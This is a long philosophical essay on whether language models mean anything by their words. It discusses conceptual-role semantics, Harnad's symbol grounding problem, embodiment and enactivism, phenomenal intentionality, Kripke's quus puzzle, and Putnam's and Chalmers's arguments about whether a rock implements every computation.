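y² = 130² − 50² = 14,400, so y = 120 or −120

M is therefore 120 km directly above or below N. The table gives the distance from M to N as 120 km, a number the calculation didn't use, so the map is consistent.

The table doesn't fix K's position or the direction of L, so we can slide and rotate the map freely. We can also flip it over, since M fits equally well above or below the line. The letters could stand for towns in France or Peru, or for craters on the Moon. A language model that learned only how words relate would have a similar problem. It might place "bat" correctly between "owl" and "mouse" but have nothing to connect the whole arrangement to animals.

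However, anyone with a little outside information, such as where K, L and M really are, can find N, and could find a thousand other towns from a longer table. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a comparable result in translation. Given a few dozen known pairs, such as numerals or loan words, researchers were able to align the vectors of two languages well enough to produce a bilingual dictionary. Later they did this without any known pairs by training two networks against each other. One adjusted the first language's vectors to resemble the second's, while the other was trained to distinguish the adjusted vectors from the second language's real vectors.

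A large enough map might likewise match only one region of the Earth, but finding that region requires comparing the map with an atlas, which is another representation. Søgaard accepts that the same is true of models. He calls a match with another representation of the world "weak" referential semantics, and a connection with the world itself "strong". He claims evidence only for the weak kind.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty in 1928. If we say only that some relation holds among four things in the pattern of the table, we have said almost nothing. Any four spoons would fit the pattern, because we can invent a relation that assigns 140 to the first two spoons and the table's other numbers to the other pairs. The table describes the world only if its numbers stand for distances. Søgaard replies that the measure of similarity in a model is fixed and that the relations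 it captures are ones people can recognise, such as distance in time or being a kind of something. This rules out invented relations like the one among the spoons. But if the relations count because people recognise them, then people supply part of the connection between the model and the world. Søgaard's better reply is that models use these relations to make predictions, whether or not anyone recognises them.

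### Whether a change to one role changes them all

If a word's meaning is its whole role, any new belief about bats changes the meaning of "bat", of connected words such as "mammal", and so on through the language. Two people who seem to disagree about whether bats are blind would then mean different things by "bat", so they wouldn't really be disagreeing. Each further round of training would also change the meanings of a language model's words.

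Defenders can answer that meanings need only be similar. If the map has 1,000 towns, moving one changes only one of the 999 distances from each other town, so each of those towns' positions relative to the rest hardly changes. Piantadosi and Hill accept gradual change of this sort. They point out that the word "water" already meant something before chemists discovered its composition, and that the discovery made the concept richer. The theory still lacks an agreed measure of how similar two roles must be for people to share a meaning. Restricting the role to the inferences that define a word would help, but it is hard to say which those are. A bat with a broken wing is still a bat, for example, even though flying seems central to the word's meaning.

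Roles also don't determine whether a sentence is true. Block imagines a teenager who thinks that Michael Jackson struts, and her exact duplicate on Twin Earth, who has a matching thought about a different star. That star can't strut, so a stuntman does it for him. The two thoughts have the same role, but one is true and the other is false. Block therefore distinguishes narrow meaning, which is in the head, from wide meaning, which depends on whom or what the words refer to. Narrow meaning explains why both teenagers buy concert tickets. Together with each teenager's setting, it also determines which star she refers to.

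Block, then, never expected roles to explain all of meaning, so the objection counts only against a stronger theory than his. But it does limit what Piantadosi and Hill can claim. Even if a model has the full inferential role of "Bats are mammals that can fly", the sentence can be true only if something else makes it refer to bats.

### A circuit that fits the pattern for "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the theory even in its easiest case. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the two rules give the meaning of "and" and that a model's text conforms to them. An AND-gate, an electronic component, conforms to the same pattern, since its output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. But the gate may be part of an electrical panel that involves no sentences, and engineers can read the same gate as performing a different logical operation by swapping what the voltages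 stand for. The rules describe conjunction only if A and B stand for things that can be true or false.

A technique that Piantadosi and Hill discuss makes the difficulty vivid. In Church encoding, named after the logician Alonzo Church, one system reproduces the roles found in another. We can define TRUE and FALSE as rules for choosing between two things:

TRUE(x, y) = x

FALSE(x, y) = y

AND(p, q) = p(q, p)

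If p is TRUE, it selects the first item, q. If p is FALSE, it selects the second item, which is p itself, so the result is FALSE. AND therefore gives TRUE only when both p and q are TRUE. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a neural network could acquire logic in a similar way, by arranging its states so that they combine correctly, which would explain how it reasons correctly. But the definitions describe only how items are chosen, and a critic can ask what makes them about truth.

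Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the pattern by itself isn't enough for meaning. But to conclude that a model's "and" is meaningless, they also need to show that the model's sentences don't express anything true or false, and for that they rely on their earlier argument about intentions. Anyone who rejects that argument can accept their point about the gate and still think a model's "and" means conjunction, because it joins English sentences.

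### How much of a role text can supply

Block's definition of a role includes perception and decision-making. Seeing a bat leads people to think "bat", and the thought may lead them to close a window. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world. Saying "this is a cat" links an experience to a word, and other links connect words to actions. A model that only reads and prints text has neither kind of link.

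Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Like colour, it matters to some concepts and not to others. They think that perceiving and acting in surroundings like ours might produce the most humanlike understanding, but that a system with only one kind of input can still have some. This seems reasonable if meaning comes in degrees. The octopus could then have nearly all of the meaning of "and", most of "contract" and little of "red". "Bat" would fall somewhere in between, since text supplies the biology of bats but not the sight of one.

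Inferentialism, which the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed in its most influential form, defines roles by what a speaker ought to infer, whereas Block defines them by what a thought causes or would cause in someone's head. A speaker who asserts that bats are mammals is committed to their being warm-blooded, and other people may hold the speaker to it. If a chatbot prints that bats are mammals and then denies that they are warm-blooded, Brandom's theory counts the denial as a mistake about what follows. Block's theory has to count it as part of the role that "bat" has for the chatbot, unless it can set the denial aside as a slip.

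*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism* proposes Brandom's theory as a framework for language models. The theory fits the inferences in the text well, since models learned from people who corrected each other. It is less clear that a chatbot can be committed to anything. A chatbot will usually give a reason or a retraction when a user demands one. But it may repeat the retracted claim in its next conversation, and a person who did that would soon lose the standing to make assertions.

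### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard compares five positions on whether models have semantics. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which connects text to the world or to some representation of it.

| Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
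| Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure resembles the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Yes | Yes, through chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard defends a sixth position, on which models have both kinds of semantics and reference comes from internal structure as well as from outside. He rejects the purely syntactic view because models are too small to memorise their training text and can draw inferences that the text doesn't contain. This argument is convincing, though he suspects that defenders of the syntactic view would accept it but decline to call the result semantics.

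He argues that models have more than inferential semantics because, if they learned only relations within a language, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without starting from known translations. But researchers could do so if the relations within English resembled those within German. Similarly, if two tables listed the same distances between towns under different names, we could match the names even if neither table was connected to any real place. The dictionaries are good evidence that models learn structure shared between languages, but weaker evidence that their words refer to anything.

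Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model that already answers so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. On that view, the resulting chatbot refers and the original model doesn't, even though they are identical, and the same difference holds between their copies. Søgaard finds this absurd, but a teleosemanticist who denies that Swampman has thoughts will not. Coelho Mollo and Millière think prediction alone may sometimes be enough for reference, so they don't quite hold the view he criticizes.

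Søgaard argues against relying on chains of communication alone by comparing two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has connected "door" with slamming and the other, wrongly, with Benny. He thinks the first understands better, even though both learned from the same text and so have the same external history. He is probably right about understanding. But Mandelkern and Linzen were asking whether a model's words refer, and "door" could refer to doors in both cases.

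Søgaard suggests that internal structure fixes the reference of some words, such as those for colours, while chains of communication fix that of others, such as names. "Bat" could belong to either group, and the two might give it different referents. In a badly trained model, the relations between "bat" and other words might fit owls better than bats, even though the people who wrote the training text used the word for bats. If the chain of communication fixes the reference, the model has false beliefs, or something like beliefs, about bats, whereas if internal structure does, it has mostly true ones about owls and uses the wrong word for them.

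## The view that meaning needs a body or conscious experience

A language model can learn how "bat" relates to "owl", "wing" and "night" without ever encountering an animal. Many people think this leaves out something that no amount of text could supply, but they disagree about whether the missing thing is senses and limbs, a stake in what happens, or conscious experience. These are easy to confuse because people have all three, but one can exist without another. A robot could see and grasp things without feeling anything, and a dreamer has experiences while hardly sensing or moving.

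### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad is the best-known defender of the view that meaning depends on the senses. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he explains the problem with the example of learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. He considers this difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it. But they already have a language and know the sorts of things people write about. He thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature to read. A model trained only on text is in roughly that position.

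*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory to show why definitions alone are not enough. The difficulty already appears in an invented dictionary of six words:

| Word | Words used to define it |
|---|---|
| bat | animal, wing |
| wing | limb, flight |
| flight | movement, wing |
| limb | animal, movement |
| animal | movement |
| movement | animal, limb |

A reader who knows none of the words can't start, because the definition of "wing" uses "flight" and the definition of "flight" uses "wing". A reader who had learned "movement" and "flight" in some other way could work out "animal", then "limb", "wing" and "bat". Knowing "movement" and "wing" would work just as well. Knowing one word is never enough, because the loop between "wing" and "flight" shares no words with the loop between "animal" and "movement".

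In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) estimates that the smallest sufficient set for a real dictionary is about 1,000 words, not counting words such as "if" that don't refer to anything. He thinks children learn many more words than this from experience, rather than learning one minimal set and then reading definitions. They also learn to sort things into kinds before they can name them.

In 1990 Harnad proposed that the first words get their meaning through the senses. Seeing horses leaves a person with inner copies of the shapes horses cast on the retina. These copies are enough to judge how alike two horses look, but to recognise a horse, the person must also detect the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else. Harnad thought a neural network could learn to detect these features from examples and corrections. Someone who had learned "horse" and "stripes" through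 the senses, and was then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one.

Harnad didn't think the inner copies or feature detectors mean anything by themselves. A camera's image of a horse doesn't mean "horse", and a device that produces the word whenever a horse appears hasn't stated that anything is a horse. To do that, it has to be able to combine names into statements, like the one about the zebra.

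### What Harnad thinks language models lack

To illustrate learning from the world, Harnad imagines someone shipwrecked on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them poisonous. If the mushrooms differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible kinds. That is too many to try, so the castaway has to learn which features matter by eating some mushrooms and seeing what happens. A second person could spare the castaway many dangerous meals by explaining that the ones with red caps are poisonous, but this helps only if the castaway already knows what "red" and "cap" refer to.

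Harnad argues that language models can't learn in either way. A model trained only on text has never sorted things and experienced the consequences. Definitions don't help it, because the defining words don't refer to anything for it. It can still teach a person what a bat is, as a printed dictionary can, because only the learner has to know what the defining words refer to.

Harnad admits he is surprised by how well the models perform. One of his guesses is that, in an enormous body of text, the patterns among sentences may resemble the situations they describe in a way no human reader could notice. If so, a model has something like a map of towns drawn from a table of the distances between them. By Harnad's standards, this resemblance still wouldn't give the model's words meaning, just as a camera's image doesn't gain meaning by resembling what was photographed.

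People can refer to quarks and ancient cities they have never sensed. This is the usual reply, but Harnad's account allows for it, as the zebra shows. Someone can learn "quark" from words such as "small" and "part", provided that these lead back to words learned from experience. The examples show that a speaker needn't have sensed each thing, not that a speaker could do without senses altogether. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's contact with the world. Their argument that this difference doesn't matter to reference relies on their theory of information and selection, which doesn't require a body.

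Externalists have a more serious objection. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, so a word can refer to something its speaker can't identify. Harnad could answer that Putnam could apply thousands of other words to things, and that this made him a speaker of the language. That may be true, but most people who know a language also have eyes and hands, so it is hard to tell whether their words refer because of their experience or whether experience is only how they learned the words. Harnad makes a better case that a text-only model can't recognise a bat than that its word "bat" doesn't refer to bats.

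A machine would satisfy Harnad if nobody could tell its abilities from a person's, both in conversation and in dealing with the things it talks about. He calls this test T3 and Alan Turing's purely verbal test T2. In 1990 he left motor skills aside, though he expected them to matter as much as perception. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, calls them critical, so a model's ability to describe photographs is not enough.

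T3 is a very demanding test. Harnad points out that Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, learned enough through her other senses to acquire language. Her case shows that no particular sense is essential and raises the question of how little contact with things would be enough. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree. It assumes that text-only models have no understanding and that current models with added senses have a shallow one. On that view, a machine could understand "cup" or "bat" to some extent long before it passed T3.

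### Whether anything has to matter to the machine

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that computers have no sense of themselves that an experience could enhance or damage, and that some of what people say makes sense only to someone who has such a sense. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes, reports his remark that computers "don't give a damn". His examples involve guilt, shame and embarrassment. To translate an account of an embarrassing incident into German, for example, the translator has to understand what was embarrassing about it.

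Hubert Dreyfus had made a related argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought that people notice what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies, needs and interests, and that programmers couldn't replace these with rules about relevance. People recognise very different objects as chairs, for example, partly because they know what it is to get tired and sit down. A program with a list of facts about chairs would need rules about which facts to use, then more rules about when to apply those.

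The programs of the time gave Dreyfus and Haugeland good evidence. Harnad mentions that a program might answer questions sensibly for a while and then suddenly be unable to tell whether a phone still exists after its user hangs up and leaves the room. In Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland distinguishes his argument from Searle's. He had seen language programs fail and tried to explain why, whereas Searle argued that they would understand nothing even if they worked very well.

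But chatbots can now explain an embarrassing story and translate it into German. If these tasks required caring, chatbots would have to care, which few people believe, so one could conclude that Haugeland's explanation was wrong. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends him by treating care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions for understanding itself. It opposes "additive" theories, which, roughly, treat understanding as information processing with something added. On this defense, the chatbots' success doesn't refute Haugeland's view, but the view moves closer to Searle's because good performance no longer counts as evidence of understanding.

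The argument from care is more convincing about understanding embarrassing stories than about understanding facts in zoology. A person with no interest in bats can understand that they fly. Someone who fears bats and someone who finds them dull are thinking about the same animals, so their attitudes can't be what makes their thoughts be about bats. Haugeland's defenders can reply that a speaker has to care whether a claim is true in order to make it. That is plausible for sincere assertion, but a bored pupil can understand the sentence "bats fly" without asserting it.

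### What a bacterium has at stake

Enactive accounts, which Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson helped to develop, hold that living things have something at stake because they must keep themselves alive. A bacterium continually rebuilds itself from materials it takes in, and it dies if it stops. It swims towards sugar, which is good for it only because of what it needs. Enactivists call this sense-making. Some bacteria also swim towards methyl-aspartate, a chemical that resembles a nutrient but is almost useless to them as food. This looks like a mistake by a standard that comes from the bacterium's own needs rather than from an engineer or rater.

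Unlike the standard that teleosemanticists apply to the frog, this one depends on what the organism needs now. A bacterium that came together by chance would have needs from the start, so enactivists can avoid the verdict about Swampman that many people find absurd. They can also explain why training doesn't give a language model a standard of its own. The model doesn't rebuild itself, and printing "Bats are birds" doesn't bring it closer to falling apart.

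An organism's needs may explain why something is good or bad for it, but they don't easily explain how a person can think about bats on another continent that will never affect the person's survival. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who are enactivists themselves, don't think a bacterium's responses have any content. In their view, content appears only with shared practices such as language. If they are right, a living body might be necessary for joining those practices, but the practices would give "bat" its meaning.

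A robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself doesn't satisfy the enactivists' condition, because it can sit uncharged for a year and then start again. The robot that guards its sleeping owner in Dennett's story comes closer, since it has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries. An artificial cell that made its own membrane and replaced its own parts would be the clearest case. If self-maintenance matters rather than the chemistry of life, a machine of metal and plastic that had to keep rebuilding itself to go on existing could also qualify.

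### Robots that learn from what they do

Training on action matters most to Harnad's argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robots built by Google and the company Physical Intelligence. These robots learn from images, language, the positions of their own joints and records of actions. A network trained this way might connect the word "cup" with how cups look and how to lift one. This is much closer to Harnad's proposal than attaching an already trained language model to a machine with arms.

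How near it is depends on the training. If the records show human operators moving the robot's arm, the robot learns to copy what worked for them, whereas the castaway learned from the results of his own choices. A robot that tried different grips and kept those that held the cup would learn in the castaway's way. It would still be far from T3, but there seems to be no good reason to say that "cup" is as unconnected with cups for this robot as it is for a dictionary. A robot that photographs flying bats and learns from its misses could make a similar start on "bat".

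Enactivists think such training changes little, because the robot still has nothing of its own at stake. The castaway who chooses the wrong mushroom may die, whereas a robot that drops a cup gets a lower score, and its engineers could as easily have rewarded it for dropping cups. To give the robot a stake, they would have to make its continued existence depend on what it does. Whether they could do this without making it harder to control is a practical question, and success wouldn't show that the robot felt anything.

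### Why experience might fix what a thought is about

Masi (2024) doubts that embodiment would be enough for a machine with general intelligence and asks whether it would need conscious experience. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann goes further and argues that causal relations alone, however many, can never amount to aboutness. He writes that a thermometer's readings vary with the temperature, but it doesn't understand temperature. The example doesn't show that a more complicated system couldn't. Searle and the defenders of phenomenal intentionality, or aboutness that comes from conscious experience, offer arguments for Stegemann's conclusion.

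In a 1990 article and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle defended the "connection principle", which holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He argued from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way. A person can want water without wanting H2O, although they are the same stuff. A description of the person's neurons, or of the glass they reach for, fits both desires equally well. Searle concluded that only a conscious thought can make the desire one for water rather than one for H2O. On his view, a sleeper's belief that bats can fly is about bats because it could produce a conscious thought with that content, while the growth of insulation around nerve fibres isn't about anything because it could never become conscious.

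Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) argued that thinking has a distinctive feel, and that this feel by itself determines much of what a thought is about. For example, "There is a bat in the hall" feels different when read as a report of an animal than when read as a report of sports equipment, though the words are the same. On their view, a brain that had always been in a vat but had exactly the same experiences as an ordinary person would share much of that person's mental content. Putnam's causal constraint, by contrast, implies that the brain couldn't think about real bats at all.

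The best argument for phenomenal intentionality concerns contents that causes can't distinguish. Whenever someone sees a bat, they also see a collection of attached bat parts. Every causal connection with one is a connection with the other, as W. V. Quine observed in an example about rabbits. Harnad's feature detectors can't distinguish them either, since a detector for bats and a detector for attached bat parts would respond at the same moments. But a person who thinks "There's a bat" seems to know that the thought is about one animal and not a collection of parts. If the person is right, and causes don't determine what the thought is about, conscious experience may.

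But a difference in conceptual role, rather than in causes, may be enough to separate the two thoughts. Someone who sees one bat and is asked "How many?" answers "one", while the correct answer for attached parts would be much higher. Defenders reply that a role by itself could fit many interpretations, as Newman's objection to structure suggests. Even if they are right, they still have to explain how a feeling determines one interpretation, which isn't obviously easier than explaining aboutness itself.

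### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

People are not conscious of most of their beliefs at any given moment. Uriah Kriegel proposes in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) that an unconscious state has content only because an ideal interpreter would assign it that content. The content derives ultimately from the interpreter's conscious states. On this view, a language model could perhaps have states about bats in the same derived sense that a zoologist has beliefs about bats while thinking about something else. That might be enough for someone who argues that machines can understand.

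Angela Mendelovici is stricter in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), where she denies that a belief has genuine intentionality when nobody is thinking it. On her view, a sleeping zoologist would have no state that is really about bats. This is consistent, but psychologists explain behaviour by attributing content to states that never become conscious, such as early stages of vision that register the edges of objects. If those states really represent edges, intentionality doesn't require conscious experience. Searle answered that they only seem to represent, and that a description in terms of neurons is enough.

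Abstract thought raises a different problem for the view that experience supplies content. Descartes noted that he could understand a thousand-sided figure, although his mental image of it was confused and no different from his image of other many-sided figures. Thoughts about 1,000 sides and 999 sides differ in content, so if experience supplies that content, they should feel different. Some philosophers say they do, because thought has a feel of its own apart from images and inner speech, but others look for this feel and don't find it. Mendelovici accepts that such thoughts often have little experienced content. She holds that the rest of their content is derived, because it comes from what thinkers take their thoughts to mean.

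A machine would meet this condition if it had the right experiences, with or without a body. Even a text-only model could in principle qualify, and a robot that passed T3 might fail. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences. Harnad separates the doing side of understanding from the felt side. He grants that GPT-4 has the doing side to an astounding extent, but thinks it lacks the felt side and that its words are also ungrounded. He also writes that we have no idea why grounding without feeling wouldn't be enough.

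### The conscious copyist

In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that even a conscious language model might mean nothing by its words. He imagines a person who can't read Egyptian hieroglyphs carefully copying an inscription. The copyist is conscious and intends to draw each sign, but doesn't understand the inscription. Krzanowski concludes that consciousness isn't enough for meaning, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

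The example shows that a conscious being can write something without understanding it, so finding consciousness in a chatbot wouldn't settle whether it understands its sentences. But the example doesn't show that experience can lack content altogether, because the copyist's experience is about the shapes on the page. Horgan and Tienson could accept the whole story and reply that the copyist lacks the experience of reading the signs as words.

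Krzanowski thinks meaning also requires normativity, by which he means that a state can be correct or incorrect for the system itself. The system must be committed to what it represents, sensitive to error and responsive to reasons. He argues that current language models lack this commitment because they optimize probabilities and have no concern with truth. This infers too much from how training works, an error Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. He also argues that disturbing a model's internal numbers can make it produce grammatical nonsense, and takes this as a sign that its fluency never involved understanding. But a stroke can cause Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves a person speaking fluent nonsense, and we don't conclude that the person understood nothing before the stroke.

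Krzanowski's demand for commitment is harder to answer. A chatbot may withdraw the sentence about bats when a user objects, but it may withdraw a true sentence as readily as a false one. A system that withdrew claims only when given good evidence, and kept to the correction in later conversations, would come closer to meeting the demand. He would still want to know what made this the system's own commitment rather than a habit favoured by training. The same question arises for people, whose respect for evidence also comes partly from what their parents and teachers rewarded.

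## Whether a machine's physical make-up settles what it computes or represents

A sentence or an internal state can be wrong only by some standard, and an engineer might hope to find that standard by taking the machine apart. The electronic gate in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection to conceptual roles shows why this is hard. Its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
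|---|---|---|
| High | High | High |
| High | Low | Low |
| Low | High | Low |
| Low | Low | Low |

If high stands for 1 (true) and low for 0 (false), the gate computes AND:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
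|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both tables fit the gate. A physicist could measure every current in it without learning which one its maker had in mind.

Larger circuits have the same feature. An eight-bit adder takes in two numbers, each as a row of eight voltages, and produces the row for their sum. It counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. Given 68 and 57, it produces 125. If we read every voltage the other way round, the row that stood for n now stands for 255 − n, and the circuit computes

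255 − [(255 − x) + (255 − y)] = x + y − 255

Because the circuit returns to 0 after 255, this is the same as x + y + 1. On the new reading, 68 and 57 give 126. So one undamaged circuit computes both the sum of two numbers and the sum plus one.

The philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks that content sometimes decides between such readings. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he argues that computation and content are more closely linked than the philosopher Frances Egan allows. His example is a device that moves an arm in response to two touch sensors. If a high voltage signals contact and either sensor can move the arm, we call the device an OR gate. If a low voltage signals contact and the arm moves only when both sensors respond, we call the same device an AND gate. Shagrir attributes the difference to what the voltages represent.

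In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal, because the device receives different voltages in the two set-ups. Once we have described how it responds to each voltage, she sees nothing left for content to determine. She seems right about the arm, because its wiring links contact to one voltage or the other. But the wiring lies outside the gate, so the gate alone still doesn't determine whether it computes AND or OR.

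*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) argues that what a computer computes is our convention, which looks objective only because we tie it to the user interface, such as the screen and keyboard. If we swapped 1 and 0 throughout our description of a computer running a language model, the screen would still show "Bats are mammals that can fly." The screen therefore gives us reason to prefer some descriptions of the circuits over others, but it shows only a pattern of light, and the physics of the screen doesn't make that pattern about bats.

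### The machine that gives 5

Saul Kripke raised a related problem about error in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which follows the rule

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 rather than 5 the answer to 68 + 57 that agrees with what the person meant.

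Kripke argued that a machine's physical make-up doesn't settle whether it embodies the rule for addition. Suppose a calculator gives correct sums for years, then shows 5 when someone keys in 68 + 57. It could be a faulty adder or a quus machine in perfect order. A melted wire or slipped gear counts as a fault only relative to the program the designer intended, and another designer might have wanted the wire to melt at just that point. A real machine can also handle only so many numbers before it runs out of room or wears out, whereas addition covers infinitely many. Even a machine that never broke down would fit endless rules that differ only for numbers it can't reach.

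In practice, we can settle what a calculator computes by asking its manufacturer. But this moves the problem to the designer, because the sceptic can ask what made the designer's "+" mean plus. The designer's intentions can set a standard for the machine only if those intentions already have definite content.

### Looking for a standard without a designer

Some philosophers reply that a machine's rule is the one it would follow under ideal conditions. On this view, if the calculator shows 5 only when it overheats, it is still an adder, and heat interferes with it. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without assuming that the machine is an adder. Heat doesn't interfere with a kettle's cut-out, for example, because engineers designed it to switch the kettle off when hot. Physicists can describe ideal conditions, such as frictionless surfaces, without referring to a designer, but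 they don't conclude that a block slowed by friction has made a mistake.

The machine's structure is better evidence. A quus machine needs some part that compares each number with 57, while a faulty adder might have an ordinary adding circuit with a cracked joint. An engineer who finds the crack has good reason to expect correct sums after a repair. Such evidence doesn't fully answer Kripke, since somebody could have cracked the joint on purpose, but it makes many rival rules much less plausible.

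Selected function, which the frog's signal has through evolution, could supply a standard without a designer. Suppose the parts of an animal's brain that combine quantities are there because combining them correctly helped its ancestors find food. A wrong total is then an error even if no one intended anything. The sceptic can reply that if no ancestor ever met a group of 57 or more, brains that followed quus would have done just as well. The best answer again involves structure, since past success explains why the adding mechanism survived but wouldn't explain an extra part that checked for 57. A drawback of this account is that a device with no history, like Swampman, could never make a mistake in arithmetic.

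The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and it must process its states by a rule that responds only to certain differences among them. Electronic parts, gears or magnets could carry out the same computation if they had enough suitable states. A stomach has functions too, but they depend on particular chemicals, so digestion isn't computation. The account also allows for miscomputation. If a computer programmed to compute f breaks down and gives a different result, it has failed to compute f, not succeeded in computing some other function g.

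That matches how people talk about broken calculators. But the verdict depends on the parts having functions, and a calculator's parts presumably get their functions from the people who make and use them, which is close to what Kripke concluded. The account also doesn't determine by itself whether the gate computes AND or OR. Several of its defenders accept this and say that the gate's real computation is what the two tables have in common.

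### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam thought the problem extended well beyond gates. In the 1960s he had proposed that a physical system performs a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that on this test every ordinary object runs every program of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, using a rock as the example.

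A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example switches back and forth between A and B. Gravity and radiation from its surroundings keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes, and treat all the rock's states during one minute as a single state. Now let A stand for "the rock's state in minute 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B for "its state in minute 2, 4 or 6". The rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The method works equally well for the seven tokens of a familiar sentence:

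| Minute beginning | Putnam's automaton | A language model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | Bats |
| 12:01 | B | are |
| 12:02 | A | mammals |
| 12:03 | B | that |
| 12:04 | A | can |
| 12:05 | B | fly |
| 12:06 | A | . |

Searle made a similar claim less formally, saying that under the right interpretation his wall runs WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that whether something computes depends on an observer. This strengthens his case against strong AI, which began with the Chinese Room argument that syntax isn't enough for semantics. If he is right about the wall, an object's physical make-up isn't enough to determine its syntax either. Anyone who holds that running the right program produces a mind would then have to accept that the rock has a mind.

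### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that the rock only matches one run of the automaton, which is not enough to implement it. An implementation has to satisfy conditionals such as "if the system were in state A, it would go into state B", and the rock fails them in two ways. First, if a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state outside the mapping. Second, an automaton usually has transitions that a given run never uses, and the mapping does not cover them.

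The second failure is enormous for a language model. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000^7 = 10^35

possible inputs of seven tokens. A computer running the model would respond to each of them as the weights require. The mapping from the rock covers one conversation, and nobody could use the rock to find out what the model would print if the user asked about penguins.

Chalmers then tries to rescue Putnam's argument. He shows that any object containing a reliable clock, plus a dial that stays wherever it is set, would satisfy the conditionals for every automaton that takes no input. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one possible successor. Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, but Chalmers finds that any system that gives the right outputs would still satisfy the conditionals if it also had a dial and a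 record of past inputs. With these added, a device that always outputs 0 would count as running a program that works out whether a number is prime but outputs 0 either way.

To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires the system to have a separate part for each part of the computation, and these parts must affect one another as the computation specifies. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he considers a computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values. It has 10^1000 overall states, and an implementation must make the right transition from every one. He finds that one kind of false implementation still meets this requirement, but each of its parts has to store the whole previous state. With only three parts, such a system triples in size at each step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times as large. No real object grows this way, though Chalmers admits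 that his account needs a further condition to rule out such a system in principle.

Some critics doubt that unused transitions can matter so much. Chalmers reports a puzzle from Tim Maudlin. Suppose we block a connection that would have been needed only if things had gone differently. Nothing that actually happens changes, so it seems strange that the system's conscious experience should change. Bishop argues this side against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. The puzzle is a serious problem for the view that running a program produces experience. It is much weaker support for the claim that a rock computes, since people buy a computer for what it would do with whatever they might type.

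### What this leaves open about content

Chalmers's answer works for the wall, but the gate passes his test both as an AND gate and as an OR gate, because under either reading it would give the right output for every pair of inputs. He accepts that one object can implement many computations, and that there is generally no such thing as *the* computation it performs. He insists only that whether it implements a given computation is an objective matter. On his account, then, the adder computes both x + y and x + y + 1.

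The answer also leaves open what any of the states are about. Chalmers thinks it should, because computations are patterns of causes and effects that we can describe without mentioning meaning. A machine could implement an automaton whose rules were written at random, even if the states had no sensible interpretation. He expects content to depend on causation too, as in Dretske's theory, but not to be part of what makes something a computation.

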